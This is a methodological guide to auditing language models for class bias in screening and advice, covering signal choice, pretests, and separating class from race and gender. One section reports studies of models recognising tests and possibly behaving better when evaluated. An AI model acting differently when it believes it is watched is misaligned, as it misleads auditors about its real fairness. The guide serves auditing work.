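Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and switching this on or off can change the gap. Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a plain yes or no, with Meta's details in the prompt, and found racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because it rejected nearly everyone. An audit should use the same reasoning setting as the real tool, or test both if the setting is unknown.

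Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for comparing its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations in the conditions where they had found significant gaps, and none mentioned race or gender, including those for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The researchers also edited the internal activity of open models to neutralise patterns associated with race and gender. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, so the models were evidently responding to these characteristics.

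Models may be a little more likely to disclose the influence of cues related to class. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models judging pieces of writing sometimes mentioned an author's educational status when it affected the verdict, though how often they did so varied widely between models and tasks. An explanation that mentions class is therefore useful evidence of bias, but a model may still be biased if its explanation doesn't mention class.

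### Silent version changes

A developer can replace the model behind a product name without telling users. SocioEval lists the Mistral model with the highest rate as "mistral-small-latest", a label that can refer to different models over time, so someone repeating the test might get a different one. Gaebler and colleagues instead gave dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13".

If the provider offers no dated version, the auditor can run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of the test. If the answers differ by more than ordinary randomness would produce, that suggests the model has changed. Results can differ a lot between versions. For example, Gao and colleagues found that both gender and racial gaps reversed after GPT-3.5-turbo.

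Auditors therefore need to repeat the test after each update. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that writing dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and doing so again whenever a model is retrained, is too slow and expensive for most software teams. It proposes having language models write the variants. That would save time, but someone would still have to check that each pair differs only in the intended signal.

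### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests, a few of them bias tests, and 333 real interactions, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen test and real interaction, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best, so later models may be even better.

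Whether models act on this is less certain, and Li and colleagues did not measure it. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a system more likely to recognise a test also scored higher on safety, but this does not prove that recognition caused the higher score. Shafiei and colleagues attribute their result to test recognition. They suggest that an explicit label makes a question look like a fairness test and so brings out the behaviour that developers trained. Their experiment fits that explanation, but they varied the label without measuring whether the models recognised the test.

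A bias audit is especially exposed to this problem, because a model that behaves better when tested would appear fair. A gap that grows as the prompt becomes more realistic is a warning sign. The auditor can also ask the model some of Li and colleagues' questions in a separate conversation, such as whether an interaction seems to come from a benchmark or from real use. It is best to include some genuine requests, since a model may label almost everything a test. More than one question is needed, because a question that works well for one model can fail for another.

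The auditor can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers, flagged answers with such remarks and found that its main result held without them. For 11 of the 15 models, fewer than 5 percent of answers mentioned a test in any condition. In a class audit, the auditor would drop both answers in a pair if either was flagged.

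Low rates like these are only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Some providers also show users only a summary of the reasoning. In *Value Leakage* (2026), clear signs of test recognition appeared in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

The prompt should therefore look as much like ordinary use as possible. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that internal signals that researchers had taken for test recognition mostly reflected the standard formatting of benchmarks. The auditor should avoid lettered answer options and any mention of grading, unless the real tool uses them. When told that the final message would be graded, two of Li and colleagues' models treated this as decisive proof of a test, even though the task was an ordinary business spreadsheet.

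### What to record

Another researcher should be able to repeat the audit from its records alone. These should include:

- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test, and settings such as temperature, memory and reasoning
- the full text of every prompt, including hidden instructions, job advertisements and all versions of each application
- how the auditor assigned signals to applications, and the order in which applicants and answer options appeared
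- every answer the model gave, including refusals and repeated attempts, with the rule for turning answers into decisions
- what the redaction step removed, the cut-off for selection, and what any human reviewer saw and decided
- the planned comparisons and the smallest difference of concern, dated before the first result, with any later changes
- who paid for the audit, and whether they sell the model or a competing product.

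If an auditor publishes the prompts, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Those models could then do well on the published applications without treating other applicants any more fairly. An auditor who expects to repeat the test can keep some applications private and compare results on the private and published sets.

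## Choosing signals of class and checking how they are read

Even a realistic prompt can't reveal class bias if the model doesn't associate the chosen signal with class. Before using a surname, school or hobby, an auditor should check that it correlates with class in the population and that both people and the model associate it with class. The results of these checks can differ. Americans, for example, seem to overestimate how much a person's taste in music reveals about their class.

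### Eight kinds of signal

Every signal conveys some part of class and something else as well. The judgments of strength in this table are rough.

| Signal | Part of class it conveys | How strongly, and where | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Class origin, mainly old or great wealth | Strong for a few elite names, as in Chile; weak for everyone else | Ethnicity, rarity, a particular famous family |
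| Home address | Average income of the neighbourhood | Moderate in cities where rich and poor live apart | Race, length of commute |
| Secondary school | Parents' income | Strong for well-known fee-paying schools, as in Britain | Quality of teaching, religion |
| First-generation status | Parents' education | Strong in the United States, where universities use the term | Determination, openness about one's background |
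| Fee waiver or financial aid | Family income | Strong in American admissions; free school meals are a British equivalent | Merit, if the reader mistakes aid for a prize |
| Sports and tastes | Culture, and the cost of some sports | Weak alone and stronger together; specific to each country | Fitness, sociability, age, region, race |
| Parents' occupation | Class origin | Strong in most countries | Family contacts or knowledge of the field |
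| Writing style | Education and culture | Weak in Britain and the United States | Ability, mood, native language |

Surnames are best at identifying the top of society. Bro and Mendoza (2021), in *Surname affinity in Santiago, Chile*, matched the surnames of 3.7 million residents of the city to the average income of the block where each lived. The variety of surnames stays about the same from the poorest neighbourhoods to the 75th percentile of income, then rises sharply. A neighbourhood at the 70th percentile therefore has a surname mix more like one at the 10th than one at the 90th. An auditor could use Chilean surnames to compare the elite with everyone else, but probably not to compare a clerk's child with a labourer's. The richest groups included Palestinian and Jewish surnames, and the poorest had mostly surnames of the Mapuche, an indigenous people, so many of these surnames also signal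 ethnicity.

An address indicates the average income of a neighbourhood, which may differ from the income of the applicant's family. How well it signals class also depends on who else is applying. Among American applicants to selective universities, 59 percent live in the richest fifth of ZIP codes, so a rich ZIP code hardly distinguishes anyone in that group.

First-generation status, meaning that neither parent has a degree, is much less ambiguous. Researchers answered nearly 1,800 advertisements for entry-level jobs with an application that either mentioned this status or left it out. According to Stanford GSB's *Do First-Gen College Grads Face Bias in the Job Market?*, the applications that mentioned it received 26 percent fewer callbacks. In a follow-up experiment, Belmi, one of the researchers, found that only evaluators who tended to believe that a person's origins have lasting effects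 rated such applicants lower. But the callback experiment compared disclosing a background with not mentioning one, so some employers may have disliked the disclosure itself. An audit could avoid this problem by having the other applicant mention that they come from a family of graduates.

Choosing sports and tastes as class signals takes the most local knowledge. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) lists hobbies by class for 12 countries. Its upper-class hobbies include squash in the United States, polo in Britain and membership of the Ikoyi Club in Nigeria. Some of its lower-class hobbies, such as watching reality TV in Britain and betting on sports in Nigeria, are poor choices for a résumé. Few real applicants would list these, and an employer might doubt the judgment of anyone who did, whatever their class. Both hobbies in a pair should be ones an applicant would plausibly list.

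Parents' occupation would look odd on most résumés, but it can fit in a cover letter, an admissions essay or a request for advice.

### Does the signal go with class in the population?

The largest source on extracurricular activities is *Inequality beyond Standardized Tests* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Common Application, which more than 800 American universities accept. The researchers analysed about 6 million applications from 873,615 people who applied to at least one selective university between 2018 and 2020. The form doesn't collect family income, so they used four indicators of class: first-generation status, a waiver of the application fee, the median income of the applicant's ZIP code, and attendance at a private school. They searched the activity descriptions by computer for a list of words that indicate leadership or honours, such as "captain" and "1st place".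 The computer search agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with one another.

Applicants from more privileged backgrounds listed more activities. Those with a parent who had been to college listed 41.8 percent more than first-generation applicants, and private-school applicants listed 18.7 percent more than those from public schools. Applicants without a fee waiver reported an average of 1.05 top leadership roles, compared with 0.66 for those with a waiver, mostly because they took part in more activities. In every class and racial group, applicants held a top role in about 13 to 15 percent of the activities they listed.

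A long list of activities is therefore a sign of class in this population, while the title of captain is only a weak sign among applicants with the same number of activities. An auditor should give both applicants equally long lists. Otherwise the model might rate one applicant higher for having done more, which many people would consider fair.

Parents' education predicted the number of activities applicants listed better than low income did. Among applicants from the same school with test scores in the top 5 percent, those with a fee waiver listed 0.13 fewer activities than otherwise similar applicants. First-generation applicants listed 0.69 fewer, about a tenth of the average.

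*Inequality beyond Standardized Tests* reports results for broad categories such as athletics, so they don't show whether sailing is a better sign of class than soccer. Park and colleagues cite earlier research on particular sports, which found that 45 percent of the men in tennis and lacrosse at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Williams had attended elite private high schools. That suggests a strong link, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the sports without the figure for all male students at those colleges.

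### Do people read it as class?

In a pretest, researchers show people the signal and ask what they infer from it. Before sending out résumés, Thomas ran three online surveys of about 200 Americans each, on music, sports and food. Respondents rated how economically successful and well educated someone with a given taste was likely to be, and how prestigious their job was likely to be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They also rated the person's class from 1 (poor) to 5 (upper class). They rated people who sail, golf or play tennis higher than those who box, bowl or play basketball, and fans of opera higher than fans of rap.

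Thomas also compared the ratings for music with a national survey of what people listen to. Opera fans were 57 percent more likely than rap fans to have a bachelor's degree and 25 percent more likely to have a household income of at least $75,000. Respondents seemed to imagine a larger difference, perhaps because they forgot how few people are upper class. An auditor can still use a signal that people exaggerate, because employers act on what they believe about an applicant. But the auditor shouldn't claim that the result shows how employers treat actual opera fans.

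A signal that conveys class on its own may barely affect perceived class in a full application. In Thomas's manipulation check, which used complete résumés, the reported test implies that the two versions differed in perceived class by only about 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen rating of the highbrow applicant would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other applicant only about 58 percent of the time. Auditors should therefore pretest the complete application as well as the separate items.

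The pretest should also measure what else people infer from a signal. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) had 4,026 people in the United States judge 600 names by guessing each person's race, income band, highest qualification and citizenship. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. A researcher who asked only about income would have missed this. In two of the three surveys, the researchers used attention checks and flagged anyone who finished in less than 40 percent of the median time, because careless answers make a signal look weaker than it is.

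An auditor studying class origin should reword such questions to ask what kind of family the applicant grew up in, because "What income would this person make?" is about the applicant's own position.

The people who take the pretest should resemble those who make the real decision. USC Schaeffer's *Are We All Snobs?* describes a nationally representative American experiment with invented social media profiles. College-educated respondents thought people with highbrow tastes were more competent, but other respondents did not. A pretest on the general public could therefore understate how much competence a college-educated recruiter infers from a highbrow hobby.

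### Does the model read it as class?

An auditor can give a model much the same pretest, but the model may decline to guess. It is best to ask both with no option to decline and with an explicit "cannot tell" option.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used both methods on eight models with Chilean surnames. In the forced version, the model had to divide exactly 100 points among possible backgrounds ordered by status, once for the prestige of the person's university and once for the type of secondary school. The measure of association was how many more points the model gave to high-status backgrounds for elite surnames than for common ones. In the other version, the model could answer that a surname was not enough information to judge.

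| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames, forced | Guessed for elite surnames when free to decline | Guessed for common surnames when free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini associates these surnames with high status quite strongly when it has to give an answer, but an auditor who relied on the version that let it decline would wrongly conclude that it doesn't recognize Chilean class signals. The two versions probably disagree because developers train some models not to guess personal characteristics, so the version that allows declining partly measures that training.

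The forced version can mislead in the opposite way. The model must allocate all 100 points even when it has no basis for an answer, and the question itself may prompt an inference that the model would not make while reading a job application. The auditor should therefore use the difference in points between the two versions of the application and ignore the absolute numbers.

### Ways to catch a bad signal

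Elite surnames tend to be unusual, so a model may react to their rarity. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Algorithmic Inheritance*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 600 American and Thai surnames from 0 to 10. It rated the names of prominent American dynasties 2.2 points higher for wealth than common names, but also 3.6 points lower for commonness. They also tested invented spellings that sounded like elite names. Among the Thai surnames, names from the old elite raised the model's rating of a person's intelligence by 0.66 points, and the invented versions raised it by 0.51. Since no rich family has an invented name, most of the real names' effect could come from unfamiliarity or from how the invented names resemble the real ones.

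A rarity control helps to separate these explanations by adding surnames that are as unusual as the elite ones but have no association with wealth. Abdullah X used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the association. Rarity did have some effect, though. When Claude Sonnet 5 could decline to guess, it guessed a background for 70 percent of rare surnames but only 45 percent of common ones.

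If fencing raises an applicant's score, the auditor could try an equally unusual hobby with no class association, such as juggling, to check whether the increase comes from class or from the hobby being unusual.

Using several interchangeable items for each class reduces the risk that a result reflects something peculiar to one item. If sailing, golf and rowing all raise the score, class is a more likely explanation than if only rowing does. Chen and Xiao wrote two passages for each combination of ethnic background and signal strength, so their results didn't depend on a single wording. An auditor should report the gap for each item as well as the average.

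Using one item to signal class makes a gap easier to explain, but a bundle of items gives a stronger signal. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of ethnic bias, at first included hobbies and activities among its signals. Because these might also suggest useful skills, the researchers then made résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and used job advertisements that required no particular language. The models still treated the groups differently. No résumé line signals class as neutrally, so it is best to test the strongest items separately and then together. A bundle can also become a caricature, and an applicant who sails, plays polo and collects opera recordings may lead the model to infer that it is being tested.

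Finally, grading the signals from weak to strong shows how much evidence a model needs to infer the group. Chen and Xiao used explicit, moderate and subtle hints of ethnic background, and allowed the models to answer "cannot determine". Every model identified the intended group every time from explicit hints, but with subtle hints the success rate ranged from 8.6 to 69 percent across models. An audit that used only explicit hints would have missed this difference. For class, the series might run from a taste for classical music, through membership of a sailing club, to a father who is a surgeon.

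### What a manipulation check can prove

If a model misses the signal of class, equal treatment doesn't show whether it is biased. If it recognises the signal only some of the time, the test can understate the bias. Suppose a model would favour applicants by 5 percentage points when it recognises them as upper class, but recognises the signal in only one application in five. The measured gap would average 1 point because the signal was weak, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the bias was small.

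If a model fails the manipulation check but still treats the two versions differently, the difference is real, though the auditor has no good grounds for calling it a class effect. A model that passes may still not use the association between the signal and class in its decisions. In the Chilean study, Gemini 3.6 Flash associated surnames with class more strongly than the other seven models did, yet its decisions hardly differed between elite and common surnames.

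### Writing style as a signal

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom mention their class, but their writing may suggest it. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, so the study measured how they saw their current position rather than their class origin.

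Prompts from the lowest group (steps 1 to 3) averaged 27.0 words, compared with 18.4 for the highest group (steps 8 to 10). The highest group's words were slightly more abstract, averaging 2.57 out of 5 for concreteness, compared with 2.66 for the lowest. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper's summary says that people of lower status were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", but the paper's analysis found no significant difference. This evidence therefore doesn't support using politeness as a signal of class in an audit.

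The groups also asked about different subjects. For example, lower-status users asked how to reduce debt, while higher-status users asked how long to invest. If a model gives these users different financial advice, it may be responding sensibly to their questions.

A language model asked to rewrite a prompt in a "working-class style" is likely to produce a stereotype. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first 25 words of real posts and video captions and asked them to continue. When the prompt named the writer's status, the models exaggerated some real differences, using even shorter words for lower-status writers and even longer ones for higher-status writers. Two models also wrote longer texts for higher-status writers on Reddit, although real higher-status writers there wrote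 less.

The real differences in that study are uncertain too. The researchers found lower-status writers through discussions of poverty and saving money, and higher-status ones through hobbies such as golf and sailing. They argue that features of style don't depend on the topic, which seems doubtful because someone describing their own debts will probably write "I" more often than someone comparing golf clubs.

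In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether models answer differently because of how people write. They placed 8,011 real conversations before a fixed set of questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries, so any difference in the answers came from the earlier conversation. The two models they tested gave significantly different answers to different ethnic, gender and age groups, on more than half of the questions in some subjects. But the study did not separate style from topic, or exclude people who stated their identity, so the differences may not come from writing style alone.

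Many of those differences were also tiny. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with three models. Where groups differed significantly, even the two furthest apart received different answers to fewer than one question in 50 on average, and to about two in 50 at most. Recommended salaries differed by $342 on average between such groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's demographic group did.

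Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess users' education from their conversations, and it did no better than chance. Education was among the characteristics with the smallest differences in answers. Neither study measured income or class origin, but the results suggest that ordinary conversation is a weak signal of class. If so, equal answers to such conversations would be poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

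A better test would keep the topic fixed. The auditor could recruit people from different class backgrounds and ask each to describe the same assigned situation, such as a week of chest pain, to a chatbot in their own words. The auditor would then remove any direct mention of background and check that every version contains the same medical facts. The differences in style would be real, and any difference in advice would be easier to attribute to them.

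### Worked example: a graduate job in Chicago

Suppose an auditor wants to test a model that screens applicants for a graduate job at an insurance company in Chicago. The name, degree, grades and work experience stay the same. The auditor drafts five pairs of items, which give both applicants the same number of activities and no leadership roles:

1. member of the university sailing club, or of the bowling club
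2. interest in classical music, or in country music
3. interest in French cooking, or in barbecuing
4. usher at an opera house, or at minor-league baseball games
5. a line in the cover letter about becoming interested in insurance after helping "my father, a surgeon" or "my father, a bus driver" claim for a burst pipe.

The auditor shows each item separately to people with experience of graduate recruitment and collects 400 ratings of each version. The raters score the class of the applicant's family from 1 to 5, then guess the applicant's age, race and home region, and how many hours a week the activity took. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the estimated class gap between two versions is accurate to within about 0.14 points. The model answers the same class question by dividing 100 points among the five classes.

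The auditor decides in advance to keep a pair only if the class gap is at least 1 point for people and the higher-class version gets at least 20 more of the model's points for the top two classes. The results might look like this:

| Pair | Gap for people | Gap for the model | Other difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing or bowling | 1.5 | 35 | None | Keep |
| Classical or country | 1.1 | 24 | None | Keep |
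| French cooking or barbecuing | 0.4 | 6 | None | Replace with skiing or fishing |
| Opera or baseball usher | 1.3 | 30 | People assume the baseball usher was paid | Add "volunteer, two hours a week" to both |
| Surgeon or bus driver | 2.4 | 60 | None | Keep |

After retesting the two changed pairs, the auditor puts all five items into complete applications and repeats both pretests, because the class signal may be weaker in a full application. The blind version has neutral items of similar length, such as a running club, and mentions the father without his job. The auditor also prepares substitutes for the main items, such as golf for sailing. Finally, the auditor writes two weaker versions of the application, one with only the music item and one with music, sport and the third hobby.

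Suppose that in complete applications the model's class gap is 45 points with all five items, 25 with three and 3 with music alone. If the model then invites both applicants equally often, that is evidence against class bias in the versions with three and five items, provided the test is large enough. Equal treatment in the music-only version would mean little, because the model barely connected music with class. If invitation rates differ with all five items, the auditor can test the sailing club and the father's job separately to see whether either produces the difference alone.

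## Separating class from race and gender

A class signal is hard to interpret if it also changes what the reader believes about the applicant's race or gender. An auditor therefore needs information equivalence, which means that the versions of a scenario lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute the researcher means to change. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes this as an assumption that researchers often overlook. The assumption often fails. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is. In a class audit, names that signal race also signal class, and many class signals also signal race or gender.

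### Names signal race and class together

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States judged 1,000 names. Respondents rated people with white and Asian names highest in education and income, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. Three of the surveys asked about race first, which may have brought stereotypes to mind, but the pattern was similar in one that asked only about class.

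The qualifications listed on a résumé may not fully correct these impressions. In the fifth survey, each respondent read a sentence that gave a name and a level of education. People with Black names seemed lower class than people with white names when both had only a high-school diploma, or when both had a degree from a state university. The gap was much smaller, but still present, when both had an Ivy League degree. All these surveys asked people directly about class, though, and a busy recruiter may never think about it.

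In *Do Name-based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2022) paired a survey about names with a correspondence study of US state legislators. They concluded that a name's effect reflects reactions to several traits at once.

The association between names and class is partly accurate. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades. Once they accounted for a child's circumstances at birth, a distinctively Black name did not predict worse outcomes later in life. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that this result is compatible with the discrimination found in résumé experiments. One possible reason is that a Black applicant without a distinctively Black name may get past the first screening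 and then meet the same discrimination at the interview.

Two names can also signal race equally well but differ in the class they signal. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) used New York birth records to find such pairs. For each of the names DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the children had Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris' mothers.

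Higher-class Black names like Jabari make Black and white applicants appear to have similar backgrounds, but people are less likely to recognise these names as Black. Gaddis asked 7,881 people what race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the name was in the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent of the time when it was in the quarter with the most-educated mothers. Equal treatment of a higher-class Black name might therefore only mean that readers took the applicant to be white. Adding a typically Black surname, such as Washington, raised recognition of Black first names from 75.0 to 82.5 percent.

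### Class signals also signal race and gender

Many Americans associate country music with both a modest background and white people. If the lower-class version of a résumé lists country music and the higher-class version lists something less typical of white Americans, a racial preference can look like a class preference. Thomas reduced this risk by choosing tastes associated mainly with white Americans for both versions. Dialect is harder to balance because a reader may take African American English as a sign of both race and poverty, so comparing it with standard English can't isolate class.

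An address can change the race that a surname suggests. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that a person with a given surname is of a particular race also depends on the racial make-up of the area. For example, in the 2000 census, 53.0 percent of Americans named Jackson were Black and 41.9 percent were white. Because the country had far more white people, a Black American was roughly seven times as likely as a white American to have the name. At those rates, about 28 percent of the Black and white residents named Jackson would be Black in an area that is 90 percent white and 5 percent Black, compared with about 93 percent in an area that is 30 percent white and 60 percent Black.

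An auditor who moves the same Jackson from the first area to the second therefore changes the applicant's likely race as well as the neighbourhood's income. A surname like Meyer would largely avoid this, because 96.1 percent of people with that name in that census were white. By the same calculation, only about 6 percent of the Meyers in the second area would be Black.

A first name usually makes the applicant's gender clear, so a hobby can seem unusual for that gender. If the lower-class hobby is repairing motorcycles, for example, a woman who lists it may get a reaction that a man would not. The auditor should choose hobbies that are about equally common among men and women.

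### Models make similar associations

Older language models already linked names to wealth and poverty. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, gave four models sentences about money with a gap to fill. They compared the probability of nine words meaning "poor" with that of nine words meaning "rich", using the ratio

P(poor) ÷ (P(poor) + P(rich)).

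A ratio above 0.5 means that the model leans towards poverty. The results for names were:

| Model | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.436 | 0.438 | 0.478 | 0.524 |
| Llama 2 | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.463 | 0.510 |
| GPT-2 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.508 |
| BERT | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.433 |

Three of the four models associated poverty most strongly with non-white women's names. BERT showed almost no difference, but it was also worse at choosing words that made sense. In Falcon, explicit descriptions of race and gender produced a much wider range of scores than names did, from 0.341 for white men to 0.677 for non-white women. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the figures also don't show how such associations affect decisions.

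In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four later models to invent profiles of people. They report that many of the models described people with Black names as lower class more often than people of other races. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 12 percent of profiles with Black names and 4 percent of those with white names. GPT-4o mini did so in 50 percent of profiles with Black names and 44 percent of those with white names. With 50 profiles per group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The pattern also changed when the prompt stated the person's race. Command R+ then described 90 percent of white people as upper class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 42 percent of Black people as upper class, but refused to describe white people or Black men.

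In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini described 80 percent of the people with white names as Jewish, but when the prompt just said "white", it described everyone as Christian. An auditor who used those names to compare white and Black applicants might also be comparing religions.

### Keeping race and gender the same

The easiest way to separate class from race and gender is to use the same name on both versions of an application. The name should make race and gender clear, because otherwise the model may infer them from the class signal. The auditor should also ask the model, in a separate request, to guess the race and gender of the applicant in each version. If it more often guesses that the applicant with the poorer address is Black, the shared name hasn't fully separated class from race.

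An auditor can also state facts that the reader would otherwise guess. According to Dafoe and colleagues, this evens out beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about everything else. For example, if both applications in a test for racial bias mention a father who is an accountant, the model should infer more similar family incomes, but it may still guess different religions or home towns.

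Dafoe and colleagues also suggest describing the difference as the result of chance. In a test of financial advice, for example, one client could have won a large lottery prize that the other narrowly missed. The reader then has little reason to infer that the clients differ in race, education or upbringing. However, a lottery winner may not seem upper class, so this method suits tests of current wealth better than tests of class origin.

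*Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that in some correspondence studies by email, recipients see the sender's name before they open the message but see other details only if they open it. A sentence about the sender's background therefore can't influence someone who deletes the email because of the name. This problem doesn't arise when a model receives the whole application in one request, unless the tool first sorts messages by sender or subject line.

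### Crossing class with race and gender

Keeping race and gender the same shows how class affects one group, but the effect may differ in others. A factorial design tests every combination, so two classes, two races and two genders give eight versions of each base profile.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used this design for race, gender and age. Each test gave the model a job advertisement and two candidates, and the researchers made eight versions of one candidate by changing the name and graduation date. They ran 760 such tests and repeated each version 20 times, placing that candidate first in half the repeats. This produced 121,600 choices per model. The share of applicants whom the finished models consistently rejected ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight groups, mainly because of age. An auditor could use the same design with class in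 place of age.

Suppose such an audit produced these invitation rates:

| Applicant | Higher class | Lower class | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| White woman | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Black man | 31% | 25% | 6 points |
| Black woman | 29% | 28% | 1 point |

The average class gap is 4 points, but it is 7 points for men and only 1 for women. An audit that used only women's names would have missed most of the bias. Rivera and Tilcsik would have missed it too if they had tested only women at law firms. The class gap is also slightly larger for white applicants (4.5 points) than for Black applicants (3.5 points). Confirming a difference between two gaps takes many more cases than confirming the average gap.

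Each combination of race and gender needs several names, for the same reason that each class needs several signals. The choice of names can also affect the result. Gaddis describes three audits of American employers in which researchers studied similar questions about for-profit colleges, at around the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached quite different findings on race. In one audit, researchers signalled that applicants were Black by combining typically Black surnames with generic or white first names, and found no racial discrimination. This weak signal may partly explain the difference, though the audits differed in other ways too.

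Every name should appear equally often with the higher-class and lower-class signals, so that the names' own class associations do not favour either version. The auditor should still pretest the perceived class of each name, especially for comparisons between races. In Crabtree and colleagues' surveys, most white names ranked above most Black names in perceived class, with little overlap. Names that match in perceived class are therefore unusual for at least one of the groups, and results based on them may not apply to people with more typical names.

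### How much of a racial gap is due to class?

If the names differ in perceived class, an auditor can try to subtract the effect of class afterwards. Suppose a model scores the same résumé 4 points higher under a white name than under a Black one, and the white name seemed 0.6 standard deviations higher in class in a pretest. In another test, the auditor changed only the class signals and kept the name the same, and an increase of one standard deviation in perceived class raised the score by 5 points. The estimated effect of class is then 3 points (0.6 × 5), and subtracting it leaves a gap of 1 point.

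Class would then account for 0.6 × 5 = 3 points of the gap, leaving 4 − 3 = 1 point for race and anything else the names suggest. This assumes that the race and class effects add, so that a one-standard-deviation difference in class changes the score by 5 points whatever the applicant's race.

Simple subtraction assumes that perceived class matters equally for white and Black applicants, but it may not. Suppose the racial gap is 4 points, the white applicant seems 0.6 units higher in class, and each unit is worth 5 points for white applicants but only 2 for Black ones. If the white applicant seemed as low in class as the Black one, the gap would shrink by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, to 1. If the Black applicant seemed as high in class as the white one, the gap would shrink by only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, to 2.8. There is then no single racial gap, because race matters more among applicants who seem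 higher class. A factorial design would reveal this variation, which subtraction hides.

The remainder is also less certain than the original gap, because it depends on three estimates. Suppose the 4-point gap and the 5-point effect each have a standard error of 1 point, and the class difference has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. The remaining 1 point then has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the auditor could not tell whether the model was biased by race after allowing for class.

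### Why subtracting class can understate racial bias

A deeper objection to this calculation is that it subtracts part of the racial bias as if it were a flaw in the experiment. In the United States, people often assume that Black applicants are poorer, and this assumption is one of the ways race puts them at a disadvantage.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow argued in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class. Kohler-Hausmann went further in a 2019 article, arguing that race isn't a separate trait that a researcher can switch while leaving its social meaning unchanged. An experiment that removes everything associated with being Black may no longer measure discrimination against Black people, and researchers can't decide from statistics alone what to remove.

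Crabtree and colleagues say that researchers can regard the class signal in a name as a "feature, not a bug" if they want to measure the combined disadvantage of race and class, or as a flaw if they want to isolate race. They point out that isolating race also requires assuming that the perception of race does not itself cause the perception of class. Sen and Wasow recommended studying the elements bundled together in race separately, and did not conclude that experiments on race are impossible.

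An auditor can partly avoid the dispute by finding out where the difference in perceived class comes from. Suppose people rate an applicant's class 0.2 standard deviations higher when the application says the person is white than when it says the person is Black, with the name unchanged. Then race produces 0.2 of the 0.6 difference between the two names, and the choice of names produces the other 0.4. The auditor should subtract only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The other 2 points are racial bias, including 1 point that arises because readers assume Black applicants are poorer.
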